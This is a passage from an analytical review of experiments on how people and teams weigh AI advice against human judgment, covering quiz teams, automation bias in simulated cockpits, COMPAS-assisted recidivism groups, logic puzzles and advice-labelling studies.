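The matching weights are high because the model adds evidence, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it. When a team splits into two equal pairs, an agent that sides with one pair makes that pair's answer nine times as likely as the other's, and an additive model can match this only by giving the agent most of the weight. A weight of 0.9 is therefore close to sensible in that case. It is too high when the agent backs one member against two, and far too high when the agent disagrees with a unanimous team. It is also too high for the weaker agents. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, the matching weight falls to 0.74 when the team splits two against two and to 0.45 when the agent backs one member against two.

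Ye and colleagues do not report how often each of these situations arose, so readers cannot tell whether 0.9 reflects an error.

The estimate may also be too high because the researchers probably chose w by the same lenient loss they used to compare the models. Take a two-against-two split in which an agent with a rating of 0.75 backs one pair. The model gives that pair's answer a 94% share with a weight of 0.9, and a 54% share with a weight of 0.1. If the team follows the agent, the lenient loss is 0.24 for the higher weight and 0.69 for the lower one. If the team rejects the agent, it is 0.69 for both. In such a split, the lower weight would never have the smaller lenient loss, even if every team ignored its agent. Comparing the agent-only and members-only models by the ordinary loss avoids this problem and still indicates that teams usually followed the agent, but it does not give a precise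 weight.

### Why a team might follow its agent

Ye and colleagues attribute the high weight to the teams consulting an agent only when they were unsure. Askarisichani and colleagues observed in 2020 that many members chatted only briefly because they did not know the answer.

This uncertainty affects what "correct answers" means in the finding. If each of four members is right half the time, at least one of them has the correct answer on 94% of questions. If their accuracy drops to 35% on hard questions, at least one is still right on 82%. So when an agent gives a wrong answer, somebody on the team usually has the correct one. When all four members differ, one of them must be right, but the team may have no way to tell who. Failing to identify that answer is different from overruling a confident majority. In the 2022 review, Askarisichani and colleagues refer only to "potentially correct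 answers from other group members".

The unanimity rule gives teams another reason to follow the agent. Suppose that, after the agent has answered titanium, one member thinks tungsten is 55% likely to be correct and titanium 30%. The other three are ready to submit titanium. If the member gives in, the team has a 30% chance of being right. If the member holds out and can't persuade the others, the team will certainly get the question wrong. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of persuading them is above about 55% (0.30/0.55). A member can therefore sensibly vote for an answer they believe is probably wrong.

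The agent's answer may be an easy one to agree on in such cases. Everyone sees it at the same time, it doesn't belong to any member, and the team has just paid for it. Members who might argue over whose guess to adopt can accept it without anyone losing face. The model would then give the agent a high weight, although that weight would reveal little about how accurate the members thought the agent was.

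It is unclear whether the 45-second limit strengthens this effect by cutting discussion short. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestions when they had longer to make their final decision. If the same were true of the quiz teams, a longer final phase would have made them rely on the agents more. But teams need time to reach agreement as well as to think, so only an experiment that varied the time limit for teams could show how it affects their reliance on the agents.

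### How accurately the teams judged their own members

The claim that people judged one another well but the agents poorly also depends on how well they judged people. In the 2020 study, members who gave more correct answers received more chips from their teammates, with a moderate correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Members who gave themselves more chips also received more from others, with a correlation of 0.22, so self-confidence had some influence of its own.

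By the end, about 74% of the teams unanimously named one member as the most influential, and another 23% named two members as equally influential. One team, whose members were right on 49%, 70%, 36% and 58% of the questions, identified its strongest member early on.

Team members seem to have been better at ranking their teammates than at giving each one the right amount of influence. In a statistical model that also took self-confidence into account, an extra 10 percentage points of accuracy brought a member only about 1.7 more chips from the average teammate. At that rate, the gap between the strongest and weakest members of that team would be worth about 6 chips. It would have been about 29 if the members had allotted influence by the logarithms of the Bayesian factors. The model pooled all the teams, which probably makes the difference within a team look smaller than it was.

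We would need a comparable figure for the agents to know how large the contrast was, such as the correlation between an agent's rating and its true accuracy, or the average gap between the two. Ye and colleagues collected the ratings and report that they stabilized during the experiment, but people can settle on a wrong value. The average team consulted an agent only about 12 times in all, or three times per agent if it spread its questions evenly.

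### Measurements that would settle the matter

Ye and colleagues give no measure of how well teams appraised the agents. They also do not report how often teams dropped a correct answer after consulting an agent, or how often they accepted a wrong answer.

The platform logged every member's first answer and every team's final answer, so the researchers could have counted these cases. It would be most useful to count them on questions where at least three members agreed before the team consulted an agent. On those questions, the agent's answer rarely deserved to replace the majority's, and neither a tie nor the lack of a favoured answer could explain why the team switched. The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel* came closer to this design, because each team had to agree on a guess before it saw the AI's suggestions and could then keep or change that guess.

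A count of lost answers would still not isolate the effect of AI, because no team in the experiment could consult an outside person instead of an agent. To isolate that effect, the researchers would need a second set of teams that paid the same fee for a one-word answer from a human adviser. The adviser would have to be right as often as the agent and reply at the same point in the two minutes. Any difference in how readily the two sets of teams followed wrong answers would then measure how much the AI itself contributed.

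## Experiments on how people judge an AI and a teammate

An AI agent may be harder to judge than a human teammate because people see fewer of its answers, expect too much of it at the start, or misread its mistakes. The 2022 experiment can't separate these explanations, but other experiments have tested them one or two at a time.

### How teammates earn influence

In the 2020 study by Askarisichani and colleagues, members gave more chips to teammates who were more accurate or more self-confident. A member who kept 10 more chips received about 1.1 more from the average teammate, while one who was 10 percentage points more accurate received 1.7 more. The platform never showed members one another's chips, so teammates probably noticed this confidence in the chat.

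Over the nine rounds of five questions, changes in a member's accuracy tended to precede changes in self-confidence, and both tended to precede changes in influence. For about 70% of members, past accuracy helped to predict later influence within two rounds. With only nine data points per person, this is a weak test of cause and effect. Influence weights changed little after the fourth round, when members had seen about 20 answers from each teammate. By the last round, in 90% of the teams, at least half the members ranked all four people in the same order.

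The third finding, that weaker members distinguish experts less well, has less support. Askarisichani and colleagues took a member's four shares of influence and added up the squared distances from an equal split of 0.25 each. More accurate members had higher totals, which the researchers interpreted as better recognition of expertise. But the total includes the share that members keep for themselves. Someone who keeps 60 chips and divides the rest equally scores 0.16 without distinguishing among teammates. Someone who keeps 25, gives 45 to the team's expert and 15 to each of the others scores only 0.06. Strong members have good reason to keep more chips, so their totals could be higher even if everyone judged teammates equally well. Askarisichani and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which low performers underrated high performers. Those experiments make the finding plausible,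 but their own measure does not establish it.

### Three answers per agent

Each member saw a teammate's answer to all 45 questions, but would have seen only about three answers from each agent if the team spread its dozen consultations evenly among the agents.

Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent is right 90% or 60% of the time, and the agent gets all three of its questions right. A 90% agent does this with probability 0.9³ and a 60% agent with probability 0.6³, so the evidence favours the better agent by

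(0.9/0.6)³ ≈ 3.4 to 1

An agent that is right 60% of the time has a 22% chance of getting three out of three, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in three. Three correct answers favour 90% accuracy over 60%, but one mistake in three favours 60% by 1.8 to 1. By contrast, a teammate's record of 40 correct answers out of 45 favours 90% by about 11,000 to 1.

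Even a team that reasoned perfectly would have ended with vague ratings. If it began by treating every accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely, it should rate an agent at about 83% after three right answers and about 71% after two right and one wrong. The ratings of good and bad agents would lie close together, although their true accuracies ran from 60% to 90%. The agents being machines is not needed to explain why teams struggled to judge them, since a person would have been just as hard to judge from three answers.

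The teams could have consulted the agents more often. Askarisichani and colleagues attribute their reluctance to risk aversion, but gathering enough evidence would also have used many points. It typically takes about ten answers from an agent that is right 90% of the time for the evidence to favour 90% accuracy over 60% by 10 to 1. Testing all four agents that thoroughly would have used 40 points, the reward for ten correct answers, although the advice would have earned some of those points back. A team could instead have used all 12 consultations on one agent. If 11 of the answers had been right, the odds in favour of 90% accuracy over 60% would have been about 22 to 1.

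### An AI whose answer is always visible

Scarcity should matter less when people see the AI's answer every time, as they did in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), another study from Santa Barbara. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the players answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each player divided influence points among the three players and the AI. The team scored the points its players had given to any player or AI that answered correctly, and the players then saw the correct answer.

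The results were almost the opposite of those in the 2022 review. As the rounds went on, players gave fewer points to the options the AI chose, while the points they gave to the best and worst players' options barely changed. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that teams quickly learned to distrust the AI but did not learn to trust their best player or distrust their worst. The drop in points for the AI's options was clear in one group of 13 teams and weak in the other 12 teams, which played with a different version of the AI.

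They suggest two reasons why the AI's standing fell faster. Players may have started with a high opinion of it because they knew strong systems such as ChatGPT, or they may have lost a lot of trust in it when it got an easy question wrong.

The comparison has a serious confound. The AI answered 75% of questions correctly in the first ten rounds, but some of its later answers were deliberately wrong. The players' behaviour did not change in this way, so even a perfectly fair judge might have lowered their rating of the AI but not of the humans. The humans may also have been hard to tell apart, as Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge. If a player gets 15 of 25 questions right, that result is only 1.7 times as likely with an accuracy of 60% as with an accuracy of 50%.

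The points are also an imperfect measure of appraisal. Under this scoring rule, a player who thinks the AI is 60% likely to be right and a teammate 55% likely does best, on average, by giving the AI all the points, so a small change in belief can move a lot of points. Musaffar and colleagues also counted points by answer option, so when the AI and the best player agreed, the same points counted for both.

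### Starting too high

An experiment without deliberate errors supports the first suggested reason. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of another answerer, either a person or an AI. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate as the people in each subject. Two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after every set.

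Workers who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more of the 12 questions right than they had themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. They therefore expected the AI to outscore another person by about 18 percentage points.

Feedback removed most of this gap. Estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, or 192 questions, workers still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person, a gap of 5 percentage points. For the less accurate answerers, the gap was about 0.2 questions. A lack of evidence can't explain the remaining gap, because workers had the same amount of evidence about people and machines. Still, 5 points is a modest error, and workers needed far more evidence to get that close than the quiz teams had about any agent. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had suggested in the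 early 2000s that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out. High initial expectations would also make estimates fall steeply, even if people didn't react more harshly to each error. Someone who expects 90% accuracy and finds 60% lowers their estimate more than someone who expected 65%.

Kelly and colleagues showed workers scores but never asked them to decide whether to adopt an answer, so their experiment measured what people believe about an AI, not how they use it.

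Workers also expected an AI's ability to vary less across subjects than a person's, although the two had similar strengths and weaknesses. This expectation would have helped the 2022 quiz teams, because each of their agents had the same chance of being right on every question. It would mislead people about an AI that is good at geography and poor at art history.

### Mistakes that look easy

The second suggested reason concerns mistakes on easy questions. When a person misses a question that almost everyone gets right, others reasonably conclude that this person knows little. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested for human projection, the habit of reasoning the same way about an AI.

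The experiment used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests and defined a question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, and its errors were almost unrelated to how difficult the questions were for humans. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, but ChatGPT 3.5 was useful for studying people's expectations because its pattern of errors was unfamiliar.

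Participants predicted how likely either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person was to answer a question correctly. They then learned whether ChatGPT or the person had answered a different question correctly, and revised their prediction. For every 10-point rise in a question's difficulty for humans, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore relied on human difficulty about half as much for ChatGPT as for people, when they should hardly have relied on it for ChatGPT at all. They also lowered their predictions more after a failure on an easy question and raised them more after a success on a hard one.

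In a made-up example of this habit, a quiz team has a strong agent that is right 90% of the time and a weak one that is right 60% of the time. Each agent's accuracy is the same on every question, as it was in the 2022 experiment. Half the questions are easy for people and half are hard. A team that projects fully might expect the strong agent to get 98% of the easy questions and 82% of the hard ones right, and the weak agent to get 85% and 35%.

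| What the team sees | Odds if human difficulty applied to the agent | Actual odds |
|---|---|---|
| Right on an easy question | 1.2 to 1 for strong | 1.5 to 1 for strong |
| Right on a hard question | 2.3 to 1 for strong | 1.5 to 1 for strong |
| Wrong on an easy question | 7.5 to 1 for weak | 4 to 1 for weak |
| Wrong on a hard question | 3.6 to 1 for weak | 4 to 1 for weak |

The quiz teams mostly consulted agents on questions they found hard. Projection would lead teams to give agents too much credit for right answers to those questions and to excuse wrong ones too easily. If an agent got two hard questions right and one wrong, a projecting team would favour "strong" by 1.5 to 1, although the evidence favours "weak" by 1.8 to 1. After three right answers, the team would favour "strong" by 13 to 1 instead of 3.4 to 1.

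Nobody has tested this explanation on the quiz teams, and the effect may have been small. Kelly and colleagues found that workers who saw no feedback predicted similar scores for an AI whether they thought they had done well or badly, but predicted lower scores for another person when they thought they had done badly. So people may rely less on their own difficulty to judge what an AI will find hard in trivia than they do in mathematics.

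Seeing more evidence does not necessarily correct the habit. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI, and saw the result of each choice. Humans got 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each set right. The best policy was therefore to use humans for easy questions and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended with that policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% ended with the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. People seem to have found it hard to accept that an AI could be better than humans at hard questions but worse at easy ones, and human-like features made it harder.

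Dreyfuss and Raux also describe a 2024 study by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, which found that people generalise from an AI's performance in one subject to some subjects but not others. For example, people use its performance in mathematics to predict how well it will do in physics, but not in literature. These predictions can be inaccurate, especially for larger models.

### Odd errors and ordinary ones

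An error can look bad for reasons other than the difficulty of the task. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey's answer was useless. Half of the parents saw errors that a reasonable person might make, and half saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is at least on the right subject, whereas a reply about baby food is odd. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally unhelpful.

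The odd errors reduced trust 75% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen odd errors chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so the odd errors made parents too pessimistic about it.

This may help explain why the quiz teams kept following agents they had seen fail. An agent that can only choose from four listed options can't give a bizarre answer. When it chose titanium over tungsten, it made a mistake that a teammate could have made, and sometimes had made.

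### The same record under two names

Because of algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015, people may judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, even when the errors are identical.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, tested how people react to identical records of successes and failures. They showed 900 online participants 24 sequences of eight outcomes each and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Everybody saw the same sequences, but some participants believed they came from an AI predicting share prices, some from a person doing so, and some from rolls of dice. The analysis excluded the fastest and slowest participants, leaving 810.

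Participants counted on a success more often after mostly successful sequences than after mostly failed ones, by 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the person and 30 for the dice. The difference between the AI and the person was not significant in a simple rank test, but it was in a regression that used every decision. In that regression, moving from mostly failures to mostly successes multiplied the odds of counting on the next prediction by about 14 for the AI and 19 for the person.

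After seeing mostly failures, participants had about 17% lower odds of counting on the next prediction from a person than from an AI. This small difference runs against the idea that people are harsher on machines. Participants seem to have given slightly more weight to a person's record than to an AI's, whether the record was good or bad.

Herold and colleagues then told participants how well they had judged the sequences and let them choose a source for one more. Of those who had been judging an AI, 65% chose an AI again after good results and 47% after poor ones. Of those who had been judging people, 25% chose a person again after good results and 12% after poor ones. Participants were less likely to choose either source again after poor results, and this drop did not differ significantly between the two sources.

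The experiment differs from Dietvorst and colleagues' work because share prices are hard for anyone to predict, participants never learned that one source was more accurate, and they saw a finished record instead of watching a forecaster fail. Still, it shows that labelling a source as a machine is not always enough to make people react more strongly when it fails. The steep fall in Musaffar and colleagues' experiment could therefore have come from high expectations, errors on easy questions, or an AI that deserved less trust.

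### Losing trust and still deferring

People can lose trust in an AI and still follow it, because their choice depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose a run of errors lowers a team's estimate of an AI's accuracy from 90% to 65%. On questions hard enough that each member is right only 35% of the time, the AI's answer still deserves more weight than an answer two members agree on.

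In the 2022 experiment, a team could also act on its distrust of an agent by consulting it less often or choosing a different one. The answers the team gave after consulting would then show only how it treated agents it still found worth paying for. In Musaffar and colleagues' experiment, the AI's answer appeared in every round, so any distrust had to show up in the points.

Choosing among several agents can also inflate trust. If four agents are each right 75% of the time and a team tries each one three times, there is an 89% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. If the team treats that record as the agent's true accuracy and keeps using that agent, it will rely on the agent too heavily, even though it lowered its trust in the others for every mistake it saw.

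## Experiments comparing groups with individuals

Experiments conflict on whether groups resist wrong AI advice better than individuals do. Groups ought to have some protection, because a member who knows the right answer can speak up. Researchers have tested this by giving groups and people working alone the same task and the same machine advice. Two-person crews in a flight simulator made about as many errors as solo operators. Groups predicting whether defendants would reoffend followed wrong advice more often than individuals did, while groups solving logic puzzles followed it less often.

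### Two people in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in crews of two. The pilot used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The co-pilot helped watch the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

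The aid failed to announce six events and recommended a wrong action on six other occasions. Participants knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The correct answer was therefore on the screen whenever the aid was wrong.

On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either figure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in a journal in 2000, concluded that crews and people working alone were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

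The experiment was large enough to rule out a big benefit, but not a small one. If one person follows 54% of wrong recommendations, a crew of two who check independently, either of whom can stop a mistake, would follow only 29%, or about 1.8 out of six. With 48 crews and 48 solo participants, the experiment was very likely to detect a drop that large, but it could easily have missed a drop of half an error.

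Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort on a shared task, may explain why the second person didn't help more. Skitka discusses this tendency and cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone at spotting brief flashes on a screen. Another possible reason is that the co-pilots also had their arithmetic to do. The report doesn't describe what crew members said to each other, so a co-pilot may have missed the aid's mistakes or may have noticed them and kept quiet.

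Overestimating the aid's accuracy probably doesn't explain why people followed its wrong recommendations. In a companion experiment, Skitka gave the aid to about half of 80 students, all working alone. Those who had it thought its recommendations were right 82% of the time, although they were actually right 94% of the time. These students still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong recommendations. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more of these errors, with a correlation of 0.66, although some may have reported that feeling because they had relied on the aid.

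The aid was useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.4 on average, and those without it missed 0.2.

NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study of professional pilots in crews of two, who also showed automation bias. The study included no solo pilots, so it can't show whether having a second pilot helped.

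### Predicting who will reoffend

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups, using 326 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw a short profile listing age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, beside the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used for this purpose. Group members discussed each case by text chat and had to agree on an answer.

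All participants first practised on eight cases and learned the true outcomes. COMPAS was right on five of the eight (62.5%), and the participants, who could see its predictions, were right 63.1% of the time. They then made six more predictions without feedback, earning a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer.

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, groups followed it 68% of the time and individuals 53%. When it was right, groups rejected it 24% of the time and individuals 37%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with groups right on 57.8% of cases and individuals on 55.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

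Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but were no better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones. For both, the odds of following COMPAS were about 1.5 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong.

Whether that helps depends on the AI's accuracy. Groups were 13 points more accurate than individuals on cases COMPAS got right and 15 points less accurate on cases it got wrong, so at these rates they would be more accurate overall with any AI that is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool, just above that threshold. If people followed an AI with 80% accuracy at the same rates, groups would be right 67% of the time and individuals 60%. The groups would still count as more over-reliant, even though they made better decisions.

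### The AI as starting point and tiebreaker

Chiang and colleagues read the chat logs to find out how COMPAS entered the discussions. Many groups started from its prediction, and the first participant to write addressed whether they agreed with it. Each chat opened with an automatic message stating the prediction, which encouraged this. Some groups never mentioned COMPAS.

COMPAS's predictions came without reasons, but group members supplied their own. One agreed with a prediction and pointed out that the defendant was a white woman with no prior charges. Others reposted the prediction so that the group would not forget it. Chiang and colleagues suggest that teammates may have seen such members as defenders of the AI and felt pressure to agree with them. Even when an AI's answer comes without an explanation, a group member may therefore argue for it, using reasons that have nothing to do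 with how the AI reached it.

COMPAS also served as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, another thought he would not, and a third proposed, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The first member then offered to go along with whatever the others thought.

Ties may account for much of the difference between groups and individuals. The researchers tried to form groups of three, but 43 of the 92 groups had only two members because others dropped out or the system removed them for inactivity. A pair that disagrees has no majority. The table compares the observed rates with the rates expected if divided pairs settled their disagreements by chance or always sided with COMPAS. The expected rates assume that each group member leaned towards COMPAS as often as the individuals followed it, independently of the others, and that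 groups of three went with the majority.

| How often COMPAS's prediction became the final answer | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, observed | 63% | 53% |
| Groups, observed | 76% | 68% |
| Groups, if divided pairs chose by chance | 66% | 54% |
| Groups, if divided pairs sided with COMPAS | 77% | 65% |

The last row comes close to the observed rates for groups. So discussion need not have made anyone trust COMPAS more, because a habit of letting it settle disagreements would be enough to explain those rates. Letting an AI settle disagreements is sensible when the members' views really cancel out, since any AI that does better than a coin toss is then worth following, but it is a mistake when one side has better evidence and the group stops looking for it.

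Another of the study's results counts against this explanation. Before the main experiment, participants made predictions without COMPAS, which the researchers used to measure how a defendant's race and the severity of the charge affected each person's judgment. In 13 groups, the members' tendencies conflicted. Those groups should have had more ties, yet they followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups. With so few groups, the result is tentative. Comparing pairs with groups of three would test the explanation more directly, but Chiang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

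### When groups overruled the AI

Groups that correctly overruled COMPAS were more confident in their answer than individuals who did the same (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale). In one such group, a member wrote that the defendant's single prior offence could support either prediction and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member disagreed because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first was committed as a juvenile. The other two members immediately agreed with the second.

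Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups follow the AI when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and overrule it when a member strongly disagrees with it. That would also explain the groups' higher confidence. Groups overruled 32% of COMPAS's wrong predictions, compared with 47% for individuals, so the groups may have acted mainly on the clearest cases. Their higher confidence therefore isn't evidence that they were better at catching mistakes.

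The experiment also can't show how many correct answers the groups lost. Participants saw COMPAS's prediction before forming an opinion of their own, so the over-reliance figures include mistakes that every member of a group would have made unaided. Such mistakes were probably common, since people in a pilot study who judged the same defendants without COMPAS were right only 47.5% of the time.

### Logic puzzles with first answers on record

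Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, did record what people thought before they saw the advice. They gave 19 four-option logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to several groups of four. Everyone spent the first minute answering alone. The students working alone then saw advice from a simulated chatbot and had two minutes to give a final answer. Some groups also saw the advice after the first minute and discussed it for two minutes. The other groups discussed the puzzle for one minute and settled on an answer, then saw the advice and had another minute to reconsider.

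The chatbot gave a reason for every answer and was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles. To build trust, the researchers made its first nine answers correct, so all six mistakes were among the last ten.

Natali and colleagues counted automation bias only when people had been right at first. By this stricter measure, groups showed less bias than individuals, although the paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they kept a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. Students working alone gave the right final answer 69% of the time, about the same as the chatbot's 68%. Groups that discussed first reached 75%, and groups that saw the advice first reached 79%.

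Students in both conditions reported more trust in the AI after the experiment than before, so a loss of trust does not explain why the groups resisted its mistakes.

The sample was very small. The paper describes six groups, but its test statistics and error counts fit seven, four of which discussed first. Even seven groups would have seen only 42 wrong chatbot answers in total, compared with 132 for the students working alone, and a group could lose a correct answer only if it already had one.

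Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers appears to improve performance the most, but their counts for the groups that discussed first suggest otherwise. These groups would have made 38 errors if their members' first answers had been pooled according to confidence. Discussion reduced that number by six, to 32, and the chatbot's advice and a further minute of discussion reduced it by another 13, to 19.

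### Why the results might differ

Part of the conflict may come from how much weight the human answers deserved. If each student was right half the time on the logic puzzles, the chatbot's answer has a Bayesian weight of 6.5, enough to outweigh one student (3) but not two who agree (9). Sensible groups would therefore lose fewer correct answers than sensible individuals, even if discussion didn't improve anyone's judgment.

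Teammates added much less in the COMPAS experiment. Participants were right 47.5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, slightly worse than chance, so even three of them agreeing would be no reason to overrule COMPAS. They could not have known this, because their practice results suggested that they were about as accurate as the program. Still, a group whose members know little about a case has little basis for correcting a wrong prediction.

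The tasks also differ in how easily a correct member can persuade the others. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can explain the rule, and the others can check it. Nobody can prove in a chat that a defendant will not reoffend. Trivia falls in between, because a chemist may know that W stands for tungsten but can offer the team little more than an assurance. In the cockpit, proof was always available because anyone could look at the gauge, but it was no use when nobody looked, and crews still made the errors.

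The order of events may also matter. Groups in the puzzle experiment had four answers on record before they saw the chatbot's advice, so a member who had been right had an answer to defend. In the COMPAS experiment, the prediction came first and could pull every member in the same direction, leaving no one to object. Order can't be the whole explanation, because the individuals in each experiment saw the advice at the same stage as at least some of the groups. For order to contribute, it would have to affect groups more than it affects people working alone.

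The students also met in person in groups of four, while the COMPAS groups consisted of two or three strangers who typed to each other under animal avatars. The COMPAS result is based on far more groups, so it deserves more confidence on its own task, but the larger number of groups doesn't make it a better guide to other tasks.

Members of the Santa Barbara quiz teams answered alone first, like the puzzle groups, but when they consulted an agent they mostly had weak opinions and a need to agree, like the COMPAS groups.

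### What reduced the errors

Skitka tested two ways of making crews and solo operators more careful. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation from the aid. This had no effect on errors. The other approach was training, which came in three versions:

| What participants learned before the flights | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
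| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to rely on such aids too much, in two specific ways | 2.59 |

Explaining the problem cut these errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Skitka also reports that it worked significantly better than just telling people to check, but that result looks less reliable. If the three conditions had equal numbers of participants, the spread of the scores implies a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors.

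None of the training reduced the number of events people missed when the aid didn't announce them. A wrong recommendation at least prompts people to look at the gauges. When the aid gives no alert, they have to keep watching anyway, and knowing about automation bias may not make that easier.

Another possible remedy is to have a group settle on an answer before it sees the AI's advice, though this may have a drawback. In the puzzle experiment, groups that discussed first gave up fewer correct answers for the chatbot's wrong ones than groups that saw the advice first, but they also kept more wrong answers when the chatbot was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that the groups that discussed first had grown attached to their answers, and note that these groups had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two.

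The groups that discussed first ended with 75% of their answers right, compared with 79% for the other groups. But they also started lower, with their members' pooled first answers right 50% of the time, compared with 58% in the other groups, so they improved by 25 points and the others by 21. Each arrangement had only three or four groups, and the four-point gap in final scores amounts to about three puzzles out of 76, which is too few to show which order is better.

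## Experiments that set AI advice beside human advice

In a team, the members' answers, their conversation and the need to agree all affect the result at the same time. Other researchers have instead given one person a question, along with advice from a machine, people or both, and measured how the person responds.

### The same advice under two labels

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave each online worker one of four tasks: placing paintings in an art period, recognising cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm in online comments, or guessing whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. The workers answered on a sliding scale, saw advice, and could then move the slider. One group believed the advice came from an AI and the other believed it came from people. Both groups got the same advice, based on the average answers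 of about 50 earlier workers, and read that its source was 80% accurate.

On three of the tasks, the AI label made workers about 6 percentage points more likely to change their answer. With paintings, for example, they moved the slider 52% of the time when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and 46% when it was labeled as coming from people. With sarcasm, they moved it less often for the AI label (34%) than for the human one (40%). This matched their expectations, since on average they thought an AI would beat an ordinary person at everything except sarcasm. When workers did move the slider, they moved it about equally far under either label.

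The label therefore seems to work mainly by changing how good people expect the advice to be. People who expect a machine to be good at a task are more willing to use its answer, but they don't combine it with their own any differently. The extra willingness did no harm here, because the advice was better than the workers' own judgment. With paintings, the advice raised their accuracy by 11.8 points when it was labeled as AI and 7.1 when it was labeled as human.

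The difference did not appear among 37 dermatologists who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They changed their answers about 30% of the time under both labels, although a sample this small could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compared an algorithm with a stronger source of human advice. About 1,500 participants in three experiments estimated how many people were in a photograph, then saw advice from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and changes to 150 has given it a weight of 0.5.

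In the first experiment, the advice was always correct. The algorithm label raised its weight by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, each participant saw both kinds of advice. The label made no significant difference on easy photographs, but the extra 0.04 on hard ones appeared again. The Santa Barbara teams also consulted their agents mostly on questions they found hard, so the same tendency may have affected them, but it is too small to explain why they usually submitted the agent's answer.

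In the third experiment, half the advice was bad, giving double the true number. Participants gave bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was slightly larger for the algorithm (0.14) than for the crowd (0.11), which fits algorithm aversion. But participants gave the algorithm's good advice more weight than the crowd's, and the estimates imply that the algorithm's bad advice still moved them more than the crowd's equally bad advice.

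### ChatGPT, fellow students and experts

The label on advice can matter more when the human source is a single ordinary person. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate what percentage of a news article a human had written, with the rest written by an older language model. The students then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or a fellow student and could revise their own.

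Advice from ChatGPT and from students was almost equally accurate, scoring 0.721 and 0.719 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the students weighted ChatGPT's advice at 0.59 and their peers' at 0.33.

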